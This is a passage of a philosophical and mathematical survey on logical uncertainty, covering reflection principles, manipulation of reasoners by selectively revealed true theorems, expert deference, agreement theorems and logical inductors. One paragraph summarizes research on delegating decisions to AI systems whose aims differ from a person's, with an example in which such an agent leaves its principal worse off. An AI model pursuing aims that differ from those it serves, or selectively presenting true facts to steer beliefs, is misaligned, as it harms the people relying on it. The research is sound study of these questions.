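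Huttegger (2017), in *Reflection*, adds a derivation from the value of knowledge. Decision theorists have proved that if you conditionalize on free information before making a choice, you never expect to choose worse. Huttegger requires the same of learning in general. With the numbers above, P's present credence in A is 0.45. Suppose that next month someone will offer P a ticket for 0.80 that pays 1 if A is true. P would refuse it today. The later self will buy it if its credence is 0.9, but P expects to lose 0.10 on the purchase in that case, because A is then only 70 per cent likely. That case has a probability of one half, so P expects to lose 0.05 by thinking about A before deciding, and can hardly regard the thinking as learning in Huttegger's sense.

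All three derivations can apply even when P is not logically omniscient, because they require P to be coherent only about A and Y. But they average over situations that P considers possible, and if A is a theorem, some of those situations are mathematically impossible. The derivations therefore require Hacking's wider notion of possibility. Without it, there is nothing to average, because the most accurate credence in a theorem is always 1.

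Even with Hacking's help, the Dutch book argument has a problem. If P follows a fixed procedure, next month's credence is the result of a computation, and a bookie with a faster computer could work it out today. Defending the argument would require a principled way to exclude bookies who know too much mathematics. The value-of-knowledge argument does not involve a bookie, but it assumes that learning uses no time or other resources, whereas P would spend a month thinking. We can still use it to compare the decisions P would make before and after thinking if we ignore the resources used. The accuracy argument requires neither a restriction on bookies nor the assumption that learning uses no resources, and it seems to me to hold up best.

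All three also require that P can already express the possible later credences. This is easier than foreseeing the lemmas, as Garber's approach requires, because P only needs to understand "my credence in A will be 0.9". But it excludes conjectures that P cannot formulate until next month because they use concepts P does not yet have.

### Trusting the output of a good process

Jeffrey called his general position radical probabilism, and Abram Demski applied it to logical uncertainty in 2020. In Demski's version, P trusts the ways of forming beliefs that P considers good, rather than whatever P happens to believe next, and is willing to accept whatever a good one produces next. A month of careful work continues such a process, whereas LSQ interrupts it. P can also accept whatever a careful check of the calculation will yield and still doubt what P will write down tomorrow after a sleepless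 night.

Demski concedes that this does not follow from the axioms and is only what he considers a sensible way to interpret them. The axioms do not identify the good processes, and P cannot identify them from a single change of credence. Moving the credence in A from 0.5 to 0.75 has the same effect as evidence that is three times as likely if A is true as if it is false. Every move between credences strictly between 0 and 1 is equivalent to some such evidence, including the move LSQ causes. For example, raising the credence that you can fly from 0.001 to 0.99 corresponds to evidence about 99,000 times as likely if you can fly as if you can't. Because this holds for the drug as well as the proof, P needs some other reason to trust the proof and not the drug.

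A process that supplies only correct proofs is not good enough if somebody else chooses the proofs.

### How true theorems can mislead

Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* describes a troll who manipulates a mathematician's credences by choosing which theorems to reveal, without ever saying anything false. The simplest version of the result, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, assumes that a program can compute the mathematician's credences, that these credences obey propositional logic, that no theorem of Peano arithmetic gets a credence of 0, and that the mathematician conditionalizes on each theorem they see.

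Let x be any statement in which P's credence is strictly between 0 and 1. To lower that credence, the troll looks for a theorem t that P considers at most 50 per cent likely given x. Such a theorem must exist. If P gave every theorem more than 50 per cent given x, P would give every refutable statement less than 50 per cent given x, since its negation is a theorem. We could then write a program that computes P's credence in any statement given x and outputs "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable statement, by checking whether the credence is above 50 per cent. Logicians have proved that no program that halts on every input can do this.

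The troll shows P the statement "x implies t" rather than the theorem t itself. This statement is also a theorem, because anything implies a theorem. P then rules out the cases where x is true and t is false. These cases held at least half of the probability P had given to x, and none of what P had given to not-x, so P's odds on x fall by at least half. If P began with a credence of 0.5 in x, and t was exactly 50 per cent likely given x, the new credence is one third.

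P's new credences satisfy the same four assumptions, so the troll can find another theorem and lower P's credence in x again. Ten rounds reduce even odds on x to 1:1,024 or lower. To raise the credence, the troll picks a refutable statement c that P considers at least 50 per cent likely if x is false, and shows P that c implies x. This is also a theorem, because a refutable statement implies anything. Learning it eliminates at least half the probability P gave to not-x. Twenty such rounds would raise the odds on x from 1:1,024 to at least 1,024:1.

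If the axioms do not settle x, the troll can continue forever. If they do, P will be right after seeing the proof or refutation, but until then the troll can make P nearly certain of the wrong answer. A similar effect occurs without a troll. The axiom of choice implies that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls, each the same size as the original (the Banach–Tarski theorem). Demski suggests that learning this may reasonably lower someone's credence in the axiom.

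Demski also proves a version of the trolling theorem for a mathematician who updates on the fact that t has a proof, rather than on t, and who believes that anything proved is true. The troll can then manipulate a somewhat different class of statements, but the problem remains. Demski later called the choice of this model of bounded rationality "highly questionable" in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, partly because of the trolling theorem.

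P conditionalizes at every step but still violates reflection, because the argument that conditionalizing leads to reflection assumed that P would learn exactly one statement from a list of which only one is true. The troll's theorems do not form such a list, since "x implies t" may be true alongside a thousand other implications. P also ignores the fact that the troll picked the theorem, and conditionalizes only on its content. If P knows that the next theorem will lower its credence in x from one half to one third, its current credence does not match its expected future credence, and P can foresee the error. P ought to condition on having been shown the theorem by someone with a purpose. Demski reports a colleague's comparison with a pit of coloured balls, where what you infer about the colours depends on whether you think the person showing you balls picks them at random.

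This is hard to carry out, and Demski had no good model of it. His *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* sketches an argument that trolling is fairly easy, which blocks some of the ways around the theorem. A troll with less computing power could cut the odds by a tenth at each step instead of halving them, and even odds would still fall below 1 to 1,000 in 66 steps. Outsiders worry him less than the possibility that mathematicians might mislead themselves through the order in which they choose to prove things.

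### Eisenstat's untrollable prior

Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents Sam Eisenstat's method for limiting the damage. The method combines a prior (the credences P assigns before any theorems are observed) with a rule for what to condition on.

Each sentence S has a positive weight μ(S), and the weights add up to 1. A random process announces an endless sequence of sentences, drawing each one according to the weights and redrawing if it contradicts the earlier announcements by propositional logic. P(x), the credence in x, is the probability that x appears somewhere in the sequence. When a reasoner using P is shown a theorem t, it conditions on t being the next announcement, which is more specific than t being true.

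Suppose the troll shows P a thousand theorems of the form "x implies t". Each matters only if nature announces not-t before it announces x, because x would then contradict the earlier announcements. But however many implications the troll has shown, the probability that nature announces x next is at least μ(x). P's credence in x therefore never falls below μ(x) until something P has seen contradicts x. By the same reasoning, it never rises above 1 − μ(not-x) until something P has seen implies x. If μ(x) and μ(not-x) are both 0.01, the troll can't push P's credence below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent while x remains open.

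P's credences also converge. Take a finite set of sentences with so much weight that nature will almost certainly announce x or not-x before anything outside the set. These sentences can be true or false in only finitely many combinations, so after some time the theorems have ruled out every combination they ever will. Later theorems about other sentences hardly change P's credence in x. The limit depends only on which theorems P eventually sees, not their order. If P eventually sees all the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the limiting credences are fully coherent.

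For almost all sentences, the guarantee still allows a troll to move P's credence across nearly the whole range before it settles. This is because the weights must add up to 1, as a reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn explanation of the result, pointed out, so only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any given threshold. At most 50 statements, for example, can have a weight of 0.01 for themselves and another 0.01 for their negations. Eisenstat's prior also limits the harm from selected proofs without representing the selection, so after a long run of theorems that all count against x, P still treats the next announcement as a random draw.

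*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* may also offer a way to build deference into a prior. It suggests discarding sequences that conflict with trusting a particular Turing machine's output, as well as sequences that contradict themselves. Under P, the machine's reliability would then constrain what nature can announce, much as propositional logic does. Someone would still have to choose which machine to trust.

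### Estimators that cannot predict their own errors

Other work starts from a requirement like reflection rather than from a probability distribution over all sentences. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a hypothetical program G that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π and returns an estimate, G(Y | Π). They hope to eventually use such estimators to understand neural networks, but their examples are purely mathematical.

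Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, a sensible estimate for each is 4.5, so the estimate for Y is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the true value of Y, 78.

Christiano and colleagues propose that G should not be able to predict its own errors. One formal version, iterated estimation, requires that

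G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

whenever Π′ is part of Π. Before seeing the proof about √101, G's estimate of what it will say afterwards should be 90, its current estimate. This is matching in expectation, applied to arguments instead of evidence.

Christiano and colleagues add a stronger condition, error orthogonality, which requires G to expect no correlation between the error in an estimate and any estimate based on the same arguments or fewer. The reliably wrong source, whose credence in "odd" is 0.2 for odd digits and 0.8 for even ones, fails this condition even though its average error is zero. Its error, the truth minus the credence, is 0.8 for odd digits and −0.8 for even ones. The average of the error multiplied by the credence is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.24, so a high credence from this source predicts an overestimate.

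Both conditions are attractive, but they don't help much in finding a good estimator. A program could satisfy iterated estimation by detecting questions about its own later estimates and returning its current ones, without giving better estimates of anything else. The conditions also concern G's estimates about its own code, which makes them hard to use before anyone has written that code.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried an objective substitute, requiring the errors to average to zero over a specified collection of problems. For one natural problem, they proved that finding the exact weights for combining two simple estimates is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logical puzzle. For another, which involves adding up products of the entries in a matrix, the best weighted combination of three estimates is sometimes negative even though none of the entries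 are. The choice of collection also seemed arbitrary. They concluded that the substitute was inadequate and that they had no formal condition that satisfied them.

Selective proof can mislead G here too, even when every proof is correct. Nine of the twenty digits in the example are 5 or more. These nine add up to 60 and the other eleven add up to 18, so the true sum is 78. Someone who proves only the nine larger values to G raises its estimate of the sum to 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5. Someone who proves only the other eleven lowers it to 18 + 9 × 4.5 = 58.5.

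The manipulation ends once G has seen all twenty digits, but with an infinite sum it can go on forever. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, consider sums whose terms shrink slowly and have signs that behave like coin tosses. The total is almost certainly finite, but the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity. By choosing which terms to reveal, someone can push the estimate as high or as low as they like, as often as they like.

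Letting two opponents take turns does not solve the problem. Suppose a third of the terms have a numerator of 2 and the rest have −1. The total is still almost certainly finite, but each argument for a high value moves the estimate further than a typical reply does, so the estimate grows without limit. Proving that the quantity lies between −1 and 1 does not help either, because someone choosing the arguments can still make some estimates swing between those bounds forever. Christiano, Neyman and Xu suspect that only badly behaved quantities have this problem in its severe form. They still regard the estimate as a reasonable belief when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments.

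Otherwise, they think, a reasoner needs beliefs about how the arguments were chosen. If P knows that someone picked an argument to make the estimate as high as possible, P should also take into account that this person found nothing stronger. Likewise, if P intends to spend the month looking only for results that support the conjecture, P should discount next month's credence in advance, even if every lemma will be correct.

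## When another reasoner's credences should replace one's own

If Q rather than P spends the month on the conjecture, P may have little idea which lemmas Q looked for or why, but may still know that Q is faster, more careful or better informed. How P should use Q's credence depends on which of these advantages Q has and whether Q knows it has them.

### Two ways of being an expert

The logician Haim Gaifman gave the basic definition in 1988. Q is an expert function for P if

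P(φ given Q(φ) = r) = r

for every statement φ and every value r that P thinks possible. This is conditional matching applied to all statements at once, and van Fraassen's principle is the case where Q is P's later self. The definition concerns P's attitude to Q and not Q's merits. An astrologer's credences are an expert function for a sufficiently devoted client.

An expert function need not belong to a person either. In *Deference Done Right*, Richard Pettigrew and Michael Titelbaum include objective chances and evidential (or logical) probabilities among the experts one might defer to. Coherent logical probabilities would be a perfect source about φ, but finding the probability they assign to φ is as hard as settling φ.

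Ned Hall distinguished two reasons for deferring, which Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, illustrates with an eyewitness and an advice columnist. The eyewitness is a database-expert, valuable for having more information. The columnist is an analyst-expert. She knows less about your mother-in-law than you do, but she is better at judging what the facts you give her support. Each kind of expert has its own rule:

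| Kind of expert | Rule for P |
|---|---|
| Database-expert | P(φ given Q(φ) = r) = r |
| Analyst-expert | P(φ given Q(φ given E) = r) = r, where E is all of P's evidence |

The database rule is safe only if Q has already taken account of everything P knows about φ. Suppose Q reports 0.95 for a conjecture because of a long proof, and P has found a gap in its sixth lemma. P should then adopt the credence Q would have after learning about the gap, which might be 0.6, instead of 0.95.

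Suppose Q has the same axioms as P and more computing time. Q is a database-expert when it has finished a computation or checked a proof, even though its lack of extra facts about the world makes it look like an analyst. If the question is a late digit of π, for example, Q has the output of a computation that eliminates nine of the ten possible digits, and P would do as well to read that output directly. Q is more like an analyst when the work is unfinished. Both may know the same verified cases of a conjecture and the same failed attempts to prove it, but Q is better at judging how much weight to give them.

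This distinction depends on Q being a bounded reasoner. An analyst who knew every consequence of the axioms would give credence 1 to every theorem, whatever true evidence P supplied, so perfect judgement about provable statements would amount to having a complete database of theorems.

The analyst rule also has a problem when E is mathematical. If P's evidence E includes a lemma that Q has refuted, Q gives E a credence of 0, so Q's credence in φ given E is undefined. P needs to know about the refutation, and no credence in φ can replace that information.

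Briggs doubts that the two kinds of expert are always easy to separate. Hall used the distinction to argue that objective chance is an analyst-expert. Briggs replies that if chances depend on the whole pattern of events, including future ones, chance is more like a tentative eyewitness, whose advice reflects facts the witness is not certain of. Mathematicians can be tentative eyewitnesses too. A hunch may come from good judgement or from a half-remembered calculation, and others cannot tell which from the credence alone.

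### An expert who is unsure of its own judgement

Gaifman's rule fails for some experts even when P has no private information about φ. Suppose two mathematicians, Ruth and Simon, have both worked on φ. P knows that Ruth's credence is 0.8 and Simon's is 0.2, and wants to defer to whichever of them was more careful, but does not know which one that was. To keep the example small, suppose that the more careful person leans the right way, so that there are only two possibilities, or worlds:

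| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| φ | True | False |
| The expert (whoever was more careful) | Ruth | Simon |
| The expert's credence in φ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| P's initial credence in this world | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If P learns that the expert's credence is 0.8, P can infer that Ruth is the expert and that φ is true. P should then be certain of φ, so conditional matching fails. This can happen even if Ruth has made no mistake, because she is only 80 per cent sure that she was the more careful one, and P has just learned that she was.

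Dorst and colleagues call such an expert modest and show that the problem is general. If P learns that a particular set of credences is the expert's, P must be certain that it is. But if those credences leave open whether they are the expert's, as Ruth's do, P cannot adopt all of them. So P can treat a source as an expert function only if P is certain that the source has no doubt that its credences are the expert's.

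Dorst (2016), in a draft of *Evidence*, describes a less artificial case. Three engineers share evidence about whether a plane is safe. Lois's credence is 0.5, Hiedi's is 0.9 and Mil's is 0.7. Mil was inclined towards a lower figure but compromised at 0.7 because she respects Hiedi's judgement more than Lois's. Someone reliable now tells Mil that 0.7 was the right response to the evidence. She should drop to 0.6, because she has also learned that Hiedi, her reason for going as high as 0.7, was wrong this time.

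Adam Elga's repair, New Reflection, gives the expert the information that P has before P copies it. If ρ is a possible set of credences for the expert, then

P(φ given that ρ is the expert's) = ρ(φ given that ρ is the expert's).

Both sides are 1 in world 1, since Ruth would be certain of φ if she learned that she was the expert, and both are 0 in world 2. New Reflection therefore holds in the example and also gives Mil's 0.6.

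Unfortunately, New Reflection also holds if we swap the expert's credences, so that the expert assigns 0.2 to a true φ and 0.8 to a false one, like the reliably wrong source in the earlier example. On learning that the expert's credence is 0.2, P should be certain of φ, and so would the expert on learning the same thing. New Reflection constrains what P thinks of the corrected expert, but not what P thinks of the expert's actual credences.

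In Dorst's unmarked clock case, a hand points to one of twelve positions, and a quick glimpse tells you the position to within one place either way. If the hand is at 2, after the glimpse you should give a third of your credence to each of 1, 2 and 3, and so be two-thirds confident that the position is odd. Wherever the hand is, the evidence will favour the wrong answer to "odd or even?", and you can work this out before you look. New Reflection still allows you to defer to that evidence. Dorst takes this as a reason to reject the description of the case, and as proof that New Reflection cannot be a full account of deference.

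### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues propose a rule between the two, which they call Total Trust. For every quantity X and every number t,

P's estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, should be at least t.

Total Trust extends the threshold form of deference to any quantity X, such as the number of primes in some range or the payoff of a bet. The threshold form is the special case where X is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Total Trust allows for modesty because P, on learning that the expert's estimate is high, can reasonably adopt an even higher one.

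We can check it for Ruth and Simon. Let X be x₁ in world 1 and x₂ in world 2, and suppose x₁ is larger. The expert's estimate is 0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂ in world 1 and 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ in world 2, which is lower. If t is between the two estimates, the expert's estimate reaches t only in world 1. P's estimate then becomes x₁, which is higher than the expert's and so above t. If t is no higher than the lower estimate, the expert's estimate is at least t in both worlds, so P learns nothing and keeps an estimate of 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which is also above t. If x₂ is larger, the same argument works with the worlds swapped.

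With the expert's credences reversed, Total Trust fails, because the threshold form already fails for φ.

| Rule | Expert gives 0.8 if φ is true, 0.2 if false | Expert gives 0.2 if φ is true, 0.8 if false |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional matching | Fails | Fails |
| Matching in expectation | Holds | Holds |
| New Reflection | Holds | Holds |
| Total Trust | Holds | Fails |

Dorst and colleagues also prove a test for Total Trust that doesn't require checking every quantity. P's credences must be a weighted average of the credences the expert might have. Each possible expert's credences must also be a weighted average of the other candidates' credences and the credences that person would have on learning that they were the expert. Ruth would be certain of φ if she learned she was the expert, and Simon's credence is 0.2, so her credence of 0.8 passes because it equals 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2. In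 the reversed case, Ruth's credence is 0.2 and Simon's is 0.8, so hers fails because no average of 1 and 0.8 is as low as 0.2.

Total trust also requires P's initial credence in φ to be within the range from 0.2 to 0.8. If it had been 0.9, P could not have totally trusted the expert, but New Reflection would still have held.

### Accuracy and letting the expert decide

Suppose P can pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if φ is true. P has a credence of 0.5 and would refuse the ticket if deciding alone. The expert would buy the ticket in world 1 and refuse it in world 2, so P expects to gain 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 by leaving the decision to the expert. The expert is also closer to the truth in both worlds, with a squared error of 0.04 against P's 0.25.

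Dorst and colleagues prove that these advantages, if stated strongly enough, always go together, because each is equivalent to total trust. P totally trusts an expert if and only if, for every possible decision, P expects to do at least as well by letting the expert choose. The same is true if and only if P expects the expert's estimate of every quantity to be at least as accurate as P's own, on every measure of accuracy of the kind Huttegger considered.

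The word "every" matters in each case because a better expected score on one measure is not enough to justify deferring. The following example simplifies one that Dorst and colleagues take from Pettigrew. P's credence in φ is 0.2. If φ is true, Q will prove it and report 1, and if φ is false, Q will report 0.4. P expects Q's squared error to be 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.128, which is lower than the 0.16 P expects for its own credence. But Q would always pay 0.30 for a ticket that pays 1 if φ is true, and P expects that purchase to lose 0.10. P would be wrong to let Q make that decision merely because Q has the better expected score.

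Trusting the expert's credences in individual statements isn't enough either. Dorst and colleagues used a computer to find an example in which the threshold form holds for every statement, even on further suppositions. There are three worlds, to which P gives credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. A bet pays 29 in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third, so P's expected payoff is −0.26. P knows in advance that the expert would accept the bet, because it looks worth taking on each of the three sets of credences the expert might have. P therefore should not give the expert complete control.

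Few people want to hand over every decision to another reasoner. On a single question, P may be willing to let Q decide but not to copy Q's credence, even if Q has no doubts about its own credences. For example, there might be four equally likely cases. In the first, Q has proved φ and reports 1. In the second, Q has refuted φ and reports 0. In the other two, Q has only a hunch and reports 0.6, and φ is true in one of them. If P hears that the report is 0.6, P's credence in φ should be 0.5. If P hears only that the report is at least 0.6, P's credence should be two thirds, which is above 0.6, so the threshold form holds.

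Suppose a ticket on φ costs 0.55. P would not buy it, but Q would buy it in every case except the refutation, for an average gain of (0.45 + 0.45 − 0.55)/4, or about 0.09. If P has to decide whether to delegate before hearing from Q, P should delegate. If P can hear the report first, P does better by buying only after a report of 1, for an average gain of about 0.11. It is sensible to treat a mathematician with excellent proofs but slightly overconfident hunches this way.

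Like Huttegger's derivations, all these results need Hacking's wider notion of possibility when φ is a mathematical statement. They also assume that the expert wants what P wants. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption to study when people should delegate decisions to AI systems. Total Trust in an AI's beliefs is then not enough to justify letting it make every decision. The paper assumes that the AI knows its own beliefs and aims, and that the available acts are varied enough. Under these assumptions, a person should let the AI make every decision only if, whenever the person would strictly prefer one act to another after learning the AI's beliefs and aims, the AI would too.

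One of their examples shows that delegating to someone better informed can leave you worse off. Alice may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it closed and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average. Before deciding for her, Bob learns one amount that is not in the box. If he wanted only what Alice wants, he would leave the box closed only if he learned that it did not contain the 8, and Alice would get 14/6, or about 2.33, on average. But suppose Bob's beliefs are just as accurate, and opening the box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to him than to Alice, with equal probability. Averaging over the twelve equally likely cases, Alice now gets 23/12, or about 1.92, which is less than the 2 she would get by opening the box herself, so she should not delegate.

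Herrmann and colleagues think it can still be reasonable to delegate a limited range of decisions to someone with different aims, as people do with financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. P could also adopt Bob's credences without delegating the decision, but only if P can find out what those credences are. Someone who benefits from P's believing φ may misreport their credence, or choose which true theorems to mention, as the troll did.

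### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Suppose P has its own reasons about φ and then hears from a source that is clearly more reliable. Linda Zagzebski, following Joseph Raz's work on authority, argues that the source's view should replace P's reasons rather than be added to them. The main argument for this position, known as preemptionism, is based on track records. If the authority is right more often than P, then P will be right most often by always following the authority, and less often if P mixes in its own judgement.

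The argument is correct about some ways of mixing. Suppose P answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time and the authority 90 per cent of the time. Assume that their errors are independent and that "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the outset. When they disagree, the authority is right with probability 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6), or about 86 per cent. P should therefore always give the authority's answer, since sometimes giving its own instead would make P less accurate.

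But P can follow the authority every time and still let its own reasons affect its credence. In this example, P's credence in the authority's verdict should be about 0.86 when P's own reasons point the other way and 0.93 when they agree. If P discarded those reasons, its credence would be 0.90 in both cases. The difference could matter for a bet or a decision about whether to check a proof again. So the track-record argument does not count against weighing the reasons properly.

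The independence assumption explains much of each side's appeal. If the authority has already considered P's reasons, those reasons should not move P's credence from 0.90, because P would be counting them twice. If it has not, ignoring them wastes information. The same condition made the database rule safe.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that the usual objections to preemptionism are stronger for AI systems that outperform human experts. Authorities can overlook things, but a system's success may lead users to assume that it has already accounted for their reasons. When a source shapes much of what people read, they may also find it harder to notice that it has misled them. Someone who gives up their own reasons and relies on an unexplained output has nothing to fall back on if the output is wrong.

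Lange proposes instead that users should treat the system's output as one reason among others. In his account, a user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders deference if the question lies outside the domain where people have validated the system, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or if the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

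The fourth condition matters most for P because it covers the gap in the sixth lemma. But Lange's last step is close to what a preemptionist would recommend. If none of the conditions applies, the user adopts the system's view, and it is hard to say what difference the user's own reasons have made. His account is more convincing as a list of cases where an authority's view should not replace one's own than as a method for weighing the two. Weighing them for P requires something like the calculation above, with an estimate of how much the two sets of errors overlap.

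### Disagreement between equals

If neither reasoner is known to be better, neither is an authority for the other to follow. In the later version of *Evidence*, Dorst imagines that you and your colleague Disa look at the same two spoons and judge which is longer. You are 70 per cent confident that it is the top one, and you find that Disa is less confident. You know that you both have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Dorst argues that you should become less confident, and that this is reasonable only if you were already unsure what the evidence supported. If you had been certain that it supported a credence of exactly 70 per cent, Disa's lower credence would only have shown that she had misjudged it.

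Mathematicians who accept the same axioms are always in something like this position, because the axioms determine everything they could prove. For P to learn from an equal's disagreement, P must doubt its own assessment of φ, and those doubts must affect its credence in φ. Without the second condition, P could conclude that it had probably misjudged the question and still keep the same credence.

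The best-known theorem about disagreement assumes that nobody has such doubts. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior credences, and their current credences in A are common knowledge, then those current credences are equal. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

To prove this, let M be the set of possibilities left open by what is common knowledge. P's information divides M into parts, and P's credence in A is the same number, p, in every part, since otherwise that credence would not be common knowledge. The shared prior credence in A given M is a weighted average of P's credences in the parts, so it is also p. The same argument for Q shows that this prior credence is q, so p = q.

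People reach common knowledge by talking. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that repeatedly announcing their credences is enough when there are finitely many possibilities. Suppose someone picks a number from 1 to 4 at random, and let A be the statement that it is 1 or 4. P knows only whether the number is in the lower or the upper half. Q knows only whether it is 4. The number is in fact 1.

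P announces a credence of 1/2. Q announces 1/3, since Q can rule out only 4. P then announces 1/2 again, and Q changes to 1/2. Q reasons that if the number had been 3, P would have learned from Q's announcement that it was not 4 and dropped to 0. Since P did not drop, the number must be 1 or 2.

Q had to work out what P would have said in a case that did not occur. This is easy with four numbers, but in general Aumann's agents must be logically omniscient, meaning that they know all the consequences of their information and of everything the other person says. The theorem is therefore almost no help with a digit of π, because two logically omniscient people already know the digit. If we count all ten values as possible, the theorem does apply, but P and Q then need the same prior over the possible results of every relevant calculation, and each must know how the other would respond to each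 result.

Robin Hanson relaxed this requirement in his 2003 article "For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?". His agents want to be Bayesians with a common prior but make computational errors. Each agent's estimate of a quantity is an ideal reasoner's estimate from the same information, plus an error. Hanson proved that if such agents agree that their estimates satisfy certain easily computed consistency conditions, they can agree to disagree about the quantity only if they also agree to disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error.

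Suppose it is common knowledge that P's estimate is at least 0.7 and Q's is at most 0.5. By Aumann's averaging argument, the ideal estimates that correspond to P's and Q's have the same average over M, so P's error must exceed Q's by at least 0.2 on average. If P and Q still disagree, they must disagree about which of them is biased. An average error depends on the prior and on how the agents calculate, and it is the same whichever possibility is actual, so neither can defend their side by claiming to have better information about the world.

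This result is natural for mathematics, and it shows that a common prior helps little. If φ is a theorem, the ideal estimate is 1 in every possible state, so P's 0.7 has an error of −0.3 and Q's 0.5 has an error of −0.5. If φ is false, the errors are 0.7 and 0.5. The disagreement is entirely about error. P cannot work out whose error is larger without settling φ, but P can look for evidence about how often each of them has been wrong before. Hanson's agents need not be logically omniscient, although the theorem defines their errors relative to an ideal reasoner who is.

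*The Complexity of Agreement* (Scott Aaronson, 2005) studies how much communication and computation agreement requires. Two agents with a common prior take turns announcing their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1. However much each of them knows, they need at most about 1/(δε²) messages to bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is at most about 1,000 messages.

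Matching in expectation limits how often P and Q can differ substantially. When P announces an estimate, Q's next estimate may be higher or lower, but on average it equals P's. Any gap between the two therefore adds to the spread of the estimates. If they still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the average square of the estimate rises by at least δε² with that message. Because estimates lie between 0 and 1, their average square cannot exceed 1, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

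The limit on messages doesn't restrict the computation needed to produce each one. Aaronson also showed how agents with limited computing power can imitate perfect Bayesians closely enough that nobody who examined their knowledge and their conversation could tell the difference. They sample possible situations and work out what the other would have said in each. The time this takes grows exponentially with 1/ε⁶, though not with the amount they know. For ε = 0.1, that exponent is of the order of a million, so the method shows that agreement is possible in principle rather than that anyone could reach it this way.

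Aaronson's agents are not logically omniscient, but they must be able to draw samples from the prior given what they know, and to calculate the disputed quantity in each sample. This is reasonable when the quantity is complicated but easy to calculate once the facts are known. But if two agents disagree about a late digit of π, calculating the quantity in even one sample means computing the digit, which would settle their disagreement.

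## How logical inductors come to trust their later beliefs

Unlike Aaronson's agents, a logical inductor has credences in statements it cannot yet settle, and it revises them every day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in the long run its present credences match what it expects to believe later, and that it also trusts its later self in a stronger sense. The proofs assume only that nobody with limited computing power can make unlimited money by betting against the inductor, so they hold however it arrives at its credences.

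### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

The condition treats credences as prices. A share in φ pays a dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Pₙ(φ) is the inductor's credence in φ on day n. If Pₙ(φ) is 0.75, anyone may buy or sell shares in φ for 75 cents that day. A deductive process issues a growing list of theorems. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

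A trader is a program that, on each day n, produces a rule for buying and selling. The rule may depend on all the prices so far, including that day's. The program must write the rule in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. The amounts the rule buys and sells must also vary continuously with the prices, a restriction that matters for sentences that refer to their own price.

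Shares in a statement that the axioms leave undecided never pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that is consistent with propositional logic and the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the inductor if these valuations, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. Suppose the inductor prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has never risked more than $50, and it gains 50 cents a day from then on.

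A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms settle neither φ nor ψ but do prove "φ or ψ". A trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents each and ten in ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once the proof of "φ or ψ" appears, every remaining assignment makes at least one of the two true, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat the purchase any number of times.

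A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues show how to build one for any deductive process. Their program works through a list of all the polynomial-time traders. On day n it combines the first n into one large trader, keeping each within a budget and giving less weight to those further down the list. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader can make at most a tiny profit, whatever turns out to be true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees such prices exist, because the combined trader's orders vary continuously with the prices.

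This criterion demands much less than immunity to every Dutch book. The buyer who had already seen the digit of π made ninety cents from P, but that isn't exploitation, because the profit stops there. Only a trader that could keep finding such opportunities in polynomial time would make unlimited money. When people learn by thinking, the Dutch book argument for reflection needs a principled way to exclude bookies who know too much mathematics, and the criterion provides one.

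### Learning ahead of the proofs

Suppose a program can write down the theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on in polynomial time. Then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, a result called Provability Induction. If the price of φₙ on day n were below 95 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share at such a price, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and start again. It would gain at least five cents each time and never risk more than a dollar. The inductor therefore comes to believe φₙ by day n, however long the deductive process takes to prove it.

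The same reasoning applies to bundles of shares. If a bundle has the same value in every assignment consistent with the axioms, its price approaches that value. The number of shares in the bundle may depend on the day's prices, but only continuously.

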